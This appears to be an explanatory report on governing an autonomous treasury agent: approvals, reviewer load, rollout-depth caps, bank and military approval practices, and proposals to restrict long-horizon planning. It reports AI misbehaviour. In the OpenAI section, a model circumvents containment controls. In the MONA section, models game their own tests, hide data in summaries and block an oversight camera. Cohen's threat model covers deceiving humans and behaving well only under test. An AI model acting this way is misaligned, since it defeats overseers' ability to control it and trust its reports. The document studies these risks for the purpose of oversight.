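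The agent can keep observing and planning while it waits. It proposes a smaller deposit of $200,000, which would leave $250,000 in the operating account at 17:00, and sends the treasurer the new plan with an explanation of why the old approval lapsed. The old approval stays lapsed even if the customer pays at 12:20. If payment could restore it, the approval could switch on and off all afternoon, and nobody would be sure which transfers it still allowed.

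Like a review trigger, a lapsed approval needs a deadline and a default action. The 17:00 payroll run depends on the $100,000 transfer, so the company could give the agent standing permission to move money from operating to payroll, up to the amount of the next run on the payment calendar. The transfer would then go ahead at 15:00 even if the treasurer is in a meeting. The deposit would still need the treasurer's approval, and forgoing the original $350,000 deposit for 12 hours would cost about $14 at the assumed 3%.

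As for the deadline, Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* includes an expense workflow that waits up to seven days for an answer, and the guide suggests escalating or rejecting the request after that. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates after 24. Those intervals may suit an expense claim, but the treasury might need to call a deputy after 30 minutes and drop the deposit request at 13:00.

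A narrow range will produce false alarms. If ordinary errors exceed it in 5% of hourly checks and are independent, 34% of approvals would lapse at least once over eight checks. If they exceed it in 1% of checks, 8% would. Real errors tend to persist from hour to hour, so the true figures are lower. Widening the range to the 99th-percentile error, perhaps $90,000 at three hours, would avoid most of these interruptions, and the missing $140,000 would still have exceeded it.

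### Reviewing 200 plans a day

An agent that plans once an hour makes 24 plans a day, so a group of companies with eight such agents would have 192, or roughly 200, to review. At 6 minutes each, 200 plans take 20 hours a day, or 140 hours a week. If each person can spend 30 hours a week reviewing, the group needs nearly five people, before allowing for holidays and sick leave.

All eight agents also plan on the hour, so a single reviewer would finish the eighth plan 48 minutes later. She would be approving its transfers using balances that were 48 minutes old, shortly before the next eight plans arrived.

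Longer approvals reduce this work. Suppose a four-hour plan takes 10 minutes to review and an eight-hour plan takes 15 (both invented):

| Hours covered | Approvals a day | Review time a day | Forecast error by the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 hours | $20,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 8.3 hours | $70,000 |
| 8 | 25 | 6.3 hours | $180,000 |

Going from one hour to four saves almost 12 hours of review a day. Extending that to eight saves only two more hours a day, while the forecast error grows by a factor of about 2.6. Lapsed approvals, which are more common over eight hours, would offset some of that two-hour saving.

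A longer approval also makes a reviewer's mistake more expensive, because the agent can make more bad transfers before anyone looks again. The company can limit the loss by capping the total amount transferred per approval. An eight-hour approval with a $250,000 cap puts no more money at risk than a one-hour approval with the same cap, though the company may take longer to notice a problem.

Review triggers save more time than either. If they select 7% of the 200 plans, a person reviews 14, which takes 1.4 hours a day even when each approval covers only one hour. The group should therefore reduce the number of plans that need a person before it makes each approval last longer, especially since a reviewer's attention fades over a long series of requests.

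### From recommendations to direct control at Google

The same pressure led Google to widen the autonomy of the system that cools its data centres. Google (2016) described a first version, built with the AI company DeepMind, that recommended cooling settings. One group of neural networks predicted energy efficiency. Two others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could check its recommendations against operating limits. Google reported using up to 40% less energy for cooling. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), data-centre managers decided whether to carry out each recommendation.

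*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without manual work, and Google gave it direct control at several data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts the results of possible actions and chooses among them.

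Google added several restrictions when it stopped requiring operators to approve each action. The system discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits that the operators define. The local control system then checks the instructions against its own limits. If the AI violates a safety constraint, control automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also exit AI control at any time, and conventional rules take over smoothly.

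Google also limited the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, which reduced the savings. The improvement over past performance still grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured.

The 40% figure describes test results and the 30% figure is an average over time. They also use different measures, so the gap between them doesn't show that direct control worked less well. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the 2016 figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to results at other sites.

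The case is encouraging but limited evidence about safety. It comes from the company itself, and Gamble and Gao don't report how often operators took over or the system failed over. It also provides little evidence about rollout depth, because the accounts describe direct predictions of future conditions, not chains of imagined steps.

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) later worked with Trane, a building controls supplier, to adapt the method for a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The AI and Trane's existing controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within comfort and equipment limits about as often as the existing controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this work as two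 live field experiments and doesn't treat it as proof of broad, lasting use.

The system predicted 15 minutes ahead and acted every five minutes. The researchers did not let it make decisions whose effects lasted much longer. Changing the order in which the cooling machines start and stop has effects over several weeks, so they left that out. Choosing how many machines to run required looking two hours ahead, because no machine could switch on and off more than once in two hours, so a hand-written rule made that decision. In treasury, the equivalent would be to let the agent make hourly payroll transfers and leave 12-hour deposits to a person or a fixed rule.

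An operator had to flip a switch before the AI could control the building. Control returned automatically to the existing system if the AI broke a constraint by more than the permitted amount or found no valid action. Either company could also switch the AI off, and it stayed off until Trane switched it back on by hand. The researchers retrained the model daily and relied mainly on tests to decide whether to use a new version. The tests checked whether the model predicted known effects of actions, because an early version had low prediction error even though it ignored the actions almost completely.

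### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

The cooling systems made a short decision every few minutes, whereas some language agents work on one task for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company gave employees limited access to such a model. The problem was how long the model ran, and the account doesn't mention a transition model or a depth cap.

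When this model met a restriction, it often kept trying where earlier models usually stopped, and it sometimes found a way around controls meant to contain it. OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't revealed this behaviour. Approving actions one at a time was also inadequate, because each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity.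 It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account.

OpenAI judged its own results and gave no catch rates, and the model may not have attempted the same actions in the replays. The order of events is still useful to a company planning its own arrangements. Access was limited enough to withdraw, and before restoring it, OpenAI tested the safeguards on the failures that had caused the pause.

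### When to widen autonomy and when to withdraw it

A company that wants to give its agent longer approvals, higher limits or more accounts should first meet these conditions:

1. The agent has a good record at its current level, in conditions as difficult as those it will face. With 95% confidence, 100 four-hour approvals without a breach rule out only a breach rate above about 3%. The eight agents could produce those 100 in two quiet days, so the record should also cover payroll runs, a month-end and some late customers.
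2. Engineers have tested the agent at the new length. Good results over one hour don't show how it behaves over eight.
3. The forecast covers the consequences of every action the agent may now take, or another safeguard does.
4. Software outside the agent enforces the limits and the expiry of approvals.
5. Staff have practised taking over, including in the middle of a plan, and the fallback rules have kept scheduled payments going.

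The company should widen one limit at a time. If it raises the amount, adds an account and doubles the execution length in the same week, it will struggle to tell which change caused a problem. The first increase should be small. Lazic and colleagues gave similar advice for fan and valve settings, recommending that operators without past data start with a conservative range and expand it gradually.

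Withdrawing an agent's wider permissions takes much less evidence than granting them. One transfer outside an approval is enough, as is any attempt to get around a limit, because either means that the controls or the agent's behaviour differ from what the company assumed. A month in which forecasts miss their range twice as often as expected is also enough. The agent should also lose these permissions when the conditions they depend on no longer hold, for example when the bank changes its notice period or nobody is available to take over.

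Software should make the reduction automatically, because staff may be asleep or reluctant to interrupt a profitable system. It doesn't have to switch the agent off. For a forecasting problem, returning to one-hour approvals and no deposits may be enough. If the agent has tried to evade a limit, it should make no transfers, and the fixed payment rules should take over.

A person should always decide whether to restore the wider permissions. Before that decision, the company should find the cause and replay the incident with the new safeguards to check that they would have stopped the harm. The agent can then restart with a lower limit than before.

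## Who should approve the rollout depth

The approvals in the previous section were made with the depth cap already set. Someone has to choose that cap, and the choice affects every plan a reviewer later sees.

The candidates include a validator and the risk owner. The validator is independent of the developers and tests whether the transition model is fit for its stated use. The risk owner answers for the harm if the agent's actions go wrong. At a company with a treasury agent, the risk owner would probably be the finance director.

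### Seven possible approvers

| Candidate | Knows best | Gains from the choice of depth | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Current balances, and how far its models disagree | A higher score, at whichever depth its training rewarded | Anything its model leaves out |
| Developer | How the model and planner work | Better average results, often from a deeper cap | What a missed payroll costs |
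| Validator | The measured error at each depth | Less blame for bad forecasts, from a shallower cap | Harm beyond a short forecast |
| Risk owner | How large a loss the company can bear | More interest, if a deeper cap allows more deposits | Flaws in the tests |
| Plan reviewer | Today's deals and disputes | Quicker reviews, from a shallower cap | The effect on all the other plans |
| Senior committee | Risks across the whole company | Little from either, beyond avoiding blame | Technical detail, and changes between meetings |
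| Regulator | Failures at many companies | Fewer public failures, at whichever depth prevents them | This company's buffer and notice periods |

The agent shouldn't set its own limit on rollout depth. An agent like the one in *Imagine-then-Plan* can learn which depths are useful, but if its transition model leaves out payroll, the agent has no reason to simulate as far ahead as payday.

Developers usually answer for how well the agent performs, so if they approve the rollout depth, they will tend to favour the one with the best average result. They understand the planner and can change the depth in a minute, but someone else has to deal with the consequences of a bad plan, such as explaining to staff why their wages are late.

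The finance director has to approve the rollout depth, but she may still be biased. In the invented company with dollar accounts, an 8-hour cap and a 12-hour wait for deposit withdrawals, one $350,000 deposit a day, held for 12 hours at 3%, earns about $5,250 a year. If a missed payroll costs $150,000, it cancels more than 28 years of that income. A director whose bonus depends on interest, and who plans to leave in three years, might still want the deeper cap.

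A committee can compare the agent with the company's other risks and refuse to use it. But if eight people approve a cap, perhaps none of them will feel responsible for it, and engineers may retrain the model three times before the next meeting. A regulator is even further removed from the company's daily work, and can't easily know that 8 hours is acceptable there only because the cash buffer is $200,000.

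A sound cap on rollout depth depends on how wrong the forecast is at each depth and how much error the company can tolerate. The validator can measure the error and the risk owner can decide how much is tolerable, but neither is well placed to do both.

### What bank regulators expect

American banks have long separated the people who build a model from those who test it. The Federal Reserve issued the main guidance, SR 11-7, in 2011 and replaced it with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026. Two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), issued the same text and withdrew their own versions of the old guidance.

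The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. An analyst who reports to the developer's manager may have the expertise but lack the independence and standing. The regulators also warn about conflicts of interest between development and validation groups. They add that a separate department isn't essential, because the quality of validation depends on its rigour and not on the organisation chart.

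The older guidance, the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), gave more detail about roles. It no longer applies, but it is still a useful guide to dividing the work. The business unit that used a model was responsible for its performance, and separate control staff could restrict its use. Validators were to have no stake in whether the model passed.

The FDIC also explained why a bank shouldn't rely on users to challenge their own models. Users are less likely to question a result that favours them, and they may conclude that a model is safe because its decisions have made money so far. A finance director who has seen the treasury agent make money for six months could easily make that mistake.

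Bank validation practice suits the transition model better than the agent. A typical credit model produces an estimate for somebody to use, but the treasury agent also searches for plans, so its validator has to test the planner as well as the predictions.

The new guidance covers AI models other than generative and agentic AI, which the regulators left out because they consider both novel and rapidly evolving. It probably covers a ledger model that only predicts balances but not the agent that acts on those predictions, though it doesn't define the boundary. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

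The guidance is also voluntary. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can act on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't apply to an ordinary company's treasury.

### Senior approval of autonomous weapons

The US military requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines these as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times.

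Before development, the officials check that the design allows commanders to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. They also check that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intends, and that if it can't, it will stop or prompt the operator for input. Before fielding, they look for realistic test evidence, adequate training, and a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's environment and data.

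A modified weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. A company could adapt this rule by requiring new approval when the transition model, the accounts, the bank's terms or the permitted types of transfer change materially.

The analogy doesn't extend to rollout depth, because these officials approve a weapon, not the number of steps it may plan ahead. A weapon that selects its own targets could need their approval even if it does almost no planning, while one that plans 50 steps ahead could avoid the senior review if an operator selects every target. The limits on time and area are closer to limits on run length than on rollout depth.

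There is also little public evidence that senior approval works. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a loophole. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a department spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. That may have changed since, but the statement suggests that how the rules define which systems need approval can matter more than the approver's rank. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

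The 2023 text may also be out of date. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, new targeting doctrine already envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Anyone copying the directive should check for a newer version.

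### Accountability at JPMorgan

JPMorgan Chase's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the bank's July 2026 response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, separates accountability from oversight. Accountability means identifiable people own the system, its approved use, its controls and the important actions it takes. Oversight is how people monitor, challenge or stop it. The treasurer oversees a plan when she reviews it, but the finance director remains accountable for the cap that shaped the forecast.

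The bank recommends keeping records of who authorised an important action, within what scope, and how that authority changed as it passed between agents. It also suggests having two people approve some higher-risk actions. Both ideas suit a depth cap, because changing that one number can affect thousands of transfers.

JPMorgan's response doesn't mention rollout depth or recommend who should approve technical limits. The bank describes controls it is still building and asks regulators for examples of practices instead of fixed technical requirements. A large bank has an obvious interest in that flexibility. A smaller company could adopt the same language about accountability without having anyone able to test the model.

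### A proposal for dividing the decision

The following arrangement is a proposal that combines parts of these practices. It has no track record.

1. Before seeing any test results, the risk owner states in writing the largest forecast error the company can absorb.
2. The validator tests the model and the planner, and certifies a technical ceiling, the greatest depth at which both pass.
3. The risk owner accepts an operating cap at or below the ceiling, and names a safeguard for any consequences beyond it.
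4. The agent chooses its depth within the cap.
5. A plan reviewer may lower the depth for a single plan but may not raise it.

The arrangement needs step 1 because the ceiling depends on the chosen tolerance as well as on technical factors. At the invented company, a tolerance of $200,000 gives a ceiling of 8 hours, and one of $400,000 could give 12. If the finance director chose the tolerance after seeing the measured errors, she could raise the ceiling from 8 hours to 12 just by entering a larger amount. She should be able to raise the tolerance to $400,000 only by putting another $200,000 into the accounts.

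A validator might instead certify only 4 hours to be safe, since nobody will blame him for lost interest. The agent's rollouts would then leave out hours 5 to 8. The FDIC warned in the old bank guidance that an assumption that looks conservative may not be. The validator should therefore report the error at every depth he tested and the planted disasters the planner failed to avoid at each depth. If the finance director thinks the ceiling is too low, she can pay for a second validation but shouldn't overrule the first.

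Step 5 is unsafe because shortening the forecast can make the plan worse. Suppose a $300,000 payroll run is due at 16:00. At 09:00, the treasurer distrusts the afternoon forecast because a large customer is disputing an invoice, so she lowers the depth from 8 hours to 4. When the agent plans again, the payroll run falls outside the forecast, and the agent proposes moving the $300,000 to the deposit account.

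Allowing someone to lower the rollout depth protects the company only if the lower depth also restricts what the agent may do. If the treasurer chooses 4 hours, the software should block any transfer whose effects can last longer, unless another safeguard covers the remaining hours. The same rule must apply when the risk owner sets a cap below the ceiling or the agent chooses a short rollout. If the treasurer doubts a single plan, rejecting it is usually better than lowering the depth.

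Two careful people can still miss the same problem. For example, a longer notice period at the bank would change neither the measured errors nor the tolerance, so the approval should state the notice period it assumes and lapse when that period changes.

Dividing the decision also takes time. A company that retrains its model every week can't ask two people to repeat the whole process for each version. The validator could instead approve a fixed set of automatic tests, including the planted disasters. A new version would have to pass these tests to enter service, and would then keep the existing ceiling. The validator would still repeat the full validation periodically, since developers who see the same tests every week will start to build models to pass them.

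### A sample approval record

This record is for the invented dollar company. All names of versions, dates and figures are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Treasury agent with transition model version 3 and planner version 5 |
| Step length | 1 hour |
| Permitted transfers | Between the operating and payroll accounts, and from operating to deposit |
| Consequence horizon | 1 hour between operating and payroll; 12 hours for deposits |
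| Error tolerance | $200,000, equal to the cash buffer. Finance director signed on 1 September 2026, before the tests |
| Measured error, 95th percentile | $70,000 at 4 hours, $180,000 at 8, $400,000 at 12 |
| Technical ceiling | 8 steps (8 hours). Validator signed on 25 September |
| Operating cap | 8 steps (8 hours). Finance director signed on 28 September |
| Minimum depth | 1 step between operating and payroll. No permitted depth is enough for deposits |
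| Safeguard for hours 9 to 12 | Scheduled-payments rule, plus the treasurer's review of every deposit |
| Reviewer's powers | Reject a plan, or shorten its forecast and block transfers with longer effects |
| Disagreement | Developer asked for 10 steps. Validator refused, because nobody had measured the error at 10 hours |
| Assumptions | 12-hour notice period, current accounts, current number of candidate plans |
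| Expiry | 28 March 2027, or at once if an assumption, the step length or an untested software version changes |

The record gives the cap in both steps and hours so that nobody can shorten the forecast by changing the step length. The software should reject a depth that doesn't match the current record and log who tried to change the depth.

The disagreement line protects both the developer and the validator. If payments fail at hour 9, the company can see that the developer wanted a longer forecast and why he didn't get one. The validator can also use the line to decide what to measure next.

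### Exceptions and emergencies

Some requests for a deeper rollout will be reasonable, for example before a long holiday weekend. The treasurer can look at a longer forecast as extra information without anyone else's approval. If the company wants the agent to use that forecast to choose transfers, the validator and the finance director should both approve an exception with an end date and a lower cap on transfer amounts.

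Bank regulators allow something similar. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may have an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete. It then recommends telling the people affected about the model's limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The old guidance also called for a timetable for finishing the validation, since a temporary exception can last for years without one.

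In an emergency, anyone on duty should be able to stop the agent, but nobody should be able to raise the cap alone. A request for the military waiver at least goes to an official senior to those whose review would be skipped. If a finance director could waive the validator's cap at 02:00, she would be approving her own request.

The treasury has little need for such a waiver. If the bank's systems fail overnight, staff can make the urgent payments themselves and leave the deposits for later. People can't take over so easily from an agent that balances a power grid second by second. A company running such an agent should certify emergency settings in advance, because it won't have time to test a new depth during the emergency.

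### When a vendor supplies the model

A vendor may treat the rollout depth as a trade secret, or change it in an overnight update. Vendors also gain from impressive average results and usually don't pay when a customer misses payroll. JPMorgan Chase points out that a company's controls over an outside agent may depend on what the vendor discloses, and it wants policymakers to set minimum expectations for vendors.

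A company should ask a vendor for four things before it signs:

- the rollout depth and the length of a step;
- the error at each depth, measured on the company's own ledger;
- a way to lock the cap;
- notice before any update.

The validator still has to check the agent on the company's own data. Under the old bank guidance, banks that couldn't see a vendor's code had to rely more on comparing its output with other estimates and on changing the inputs to see how the output responded. The treasury's validator could add a large scheduled payment 4, 8 and 12 hours ahead and see whether the agent keeps enough cash for it.

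If the vendor won't disclose or lock the depth, the company should treat the agent as if it had no depth setting and rely on limits on money and permissions. The company also needs a plan for running the treasury if the vendor withdraws the product.

### When there are too few people

A company with an owner, a bookkeeper and a software contractor can't fill every role with a different person. The owner can be both risk owner and plan reviewer, since she bears the loss. But the developer and validator should be different people. The contractor can run the replays, but another engineer should choose the test months, add the planted disasters and check the results. That might take two days of work rather than a permanent position. The owner also needs to understand the findings well enough to act on them.

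Even outside validation may cost too much. If the engineer charges $8,000 (an invented figure) and the deposits earn $5,250 a year, the fee exceeds the first year's gain. In that case, the owner should bar the agent from the deposit account. She can reverse the remaining transfers, between operating and payroll, within an hour, so the exact rollout depth matters far less.

### Is depth an engineering detail?

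Engineers have a good case for setting the rollout depth without outside approval. Depth interacts with step length, the number of candidate plans and model quality. The best depth also differed from task to task in the *HaM-World* experiments, and a finance director could not have predicted it. If every change needs a signature, engineers may keep a bad setting to avoid the paperwork, and the people who sign may not understand what they are approving.

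Engineers can find the best rollout depth only after someone has decided what counts as best. A test can show that the forecast is wrong by $180,000 at 8 hours, but it can't determine whether the company should tie up $200,000 to cover that error or whether staff should bear the risk of late wages.

The objection is still partly right. The finance director doesn't need to approve a move from 8 steps to 7 if the validator has tested both and every transfer has a safeguard at either depth. She could approve a range and let the engineers adjust the setting within it. If staff can quickly reverse every transfer and the amounts are small, engineers can reasonably choose the depth on their own.

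### Proposals to restrict long-term planning

Some researchers want to restrict how far ahead AI agents plan or how long they act alone, mainly because they fear agents that people could no longer control. Their proposals concern different horizons:

| Proposal | What it restricts | Does it limit rollout depth? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2024) | Building highly capable agents that plan toward long-term goals | Not directly |
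| Osogami (2025) | Real actions in a row without a person | No, it limits run length |
| MONA (2025) | How far later rewards can influence the training of earlier actions | No |

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues made the most restrictive of these proposals in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), which would bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They worry that such an agent could "deceive humans and thwart human control", because people who might stop it are an obstacle to its goal. Testing might not reveal the danger, since a capable agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was free to act. A test in the real world could also cause irreversible harm.

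One objection concerns how a regulator would recognise such an agent. Cohen and colleagues propose treating a system as dangerously capable if its developers trained it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) notes that their only specific measure is the amount of computation used in training. An agent can also gain planning ability from computation it uses while working, such as searching a tree of possible actions, and a training threshold doesn't measure that. Cohen and colleagues could reply that an imperfect threshold is better than waiting for proof of danger that may come too late.

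A cap on rollout depth wouldn't enforce their ban. An agent that simulates only one step ahead can still pursue a goal for years if it has learned to estimate the long-term value of each state, and a treasury agent that simulates 20 hours ahead has nothing like the abilities they fear. Their proposal concerns what an agent is capable of planning, whereas the finance director is deciding how far to trust one forecast.

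Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person intervenes. If there is good evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take T actions. Developers would give a regulator a list of the permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The rule does not require a description of the state of the world, which Osogami considers an advantage because nobody can fully observe that state or list every way a catastrophe could happen.

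The evidence would be hard to collect. Even ten possible actions allow a million sequences of six, more than anyone could try, and a sequence that is harmless on a quiet Sunday may be disastrous before payday. Osogami presents the length limit as a baseline for further research. He also suggests comparing sequences by similarity, which would reduce the testing, though someone would have to show that similar sequences carry similar risks.

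Even a limit of one action would not have stopped the treasury agent, which needed only one to leave Wednesday's payroll short. Osogami would answer that developers must first exclude any action that isn't safe on its own under normal conditions. By that standard, the company would have to take deposits off the list of autonomous actions, which is sensible.

Developers would also decide what counts as one action, and could count "settle all open invoices" as one. Osogami hopes that a regulator's review would give them reason to define actions carefully. He acknowledges that agents working together need a joint count, and that he has no solution for agents that combine by chance. Software outside the agent should do the counting. Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and stop itself, but this looks weak after Santos-Grueiro's tests, in which agents often continued without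 valid approval.

MONA, or myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, changes the agent's training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 paper of the same name. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training signal for an action at step t includes the rewards that follow it:

r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount on later rewards. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's judgment:

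r_t + A_t

A_t is the overseer's approval of the action, based on how useful it looks for the future. The overseer judges the long-term effects, and the agent gets no credit for a later reward that the overseer didn't expect. Suppose a treasury agent could earn a high score at 17:00 by hiding a shortfall with a series of odd transfers that began at 09:00. Ordinary training would reinforce the first transfer, but MONA would reinforce it only if it earned enough immediate reward or approval.

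The researchers tested MONA in three simulated settings where ordinary training led models to learn multi-step tricks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. It learned to write easy tests that its own code would pass. In another, a model was supposed to summarise loan applications without sensitive details and then decide on the loans from its summaries. It learned to hide those details in the summaries so that it could use them later. In the third, an agent moved boxes on a grid under a camera that was supposed to stop it after one box. It learned to block the camera and move more. MONA largely prevented these tricks without the overseer having to detect them.

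These are small experiments, two of them with only two steps, so they show that the idea can work but not that it would work in a company. MONA also doesn't prevent a trick that earns reward within a single step. It can also reduce performance, since the agent has no incentive to learn a good long-term strategy that the overseer fails to appreciate. The researchers accept that loss to avoid strategies that people can't evaluate.

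This arrangement depends on the overseer's foresight. If she approves treasury transfers using only a six-hour forecast, her approval won't account for Wednesday's payroll, just as the agent's score didn't. She also has to judge each action before its results are known, because approval based on later results would restore the long-term incentive.

MONA doesn't determine how far an agent looks ahead after deployment. An agent trained with MONA could simulate 20 steps ahead to find an action the overseer would approve. A company could also place the trained agent inside a planner that searches 20 steps ahead for the highest total reward, and the search might rediscover the tricks the training had avoided. The company would still need someone to approve the planner's depth.
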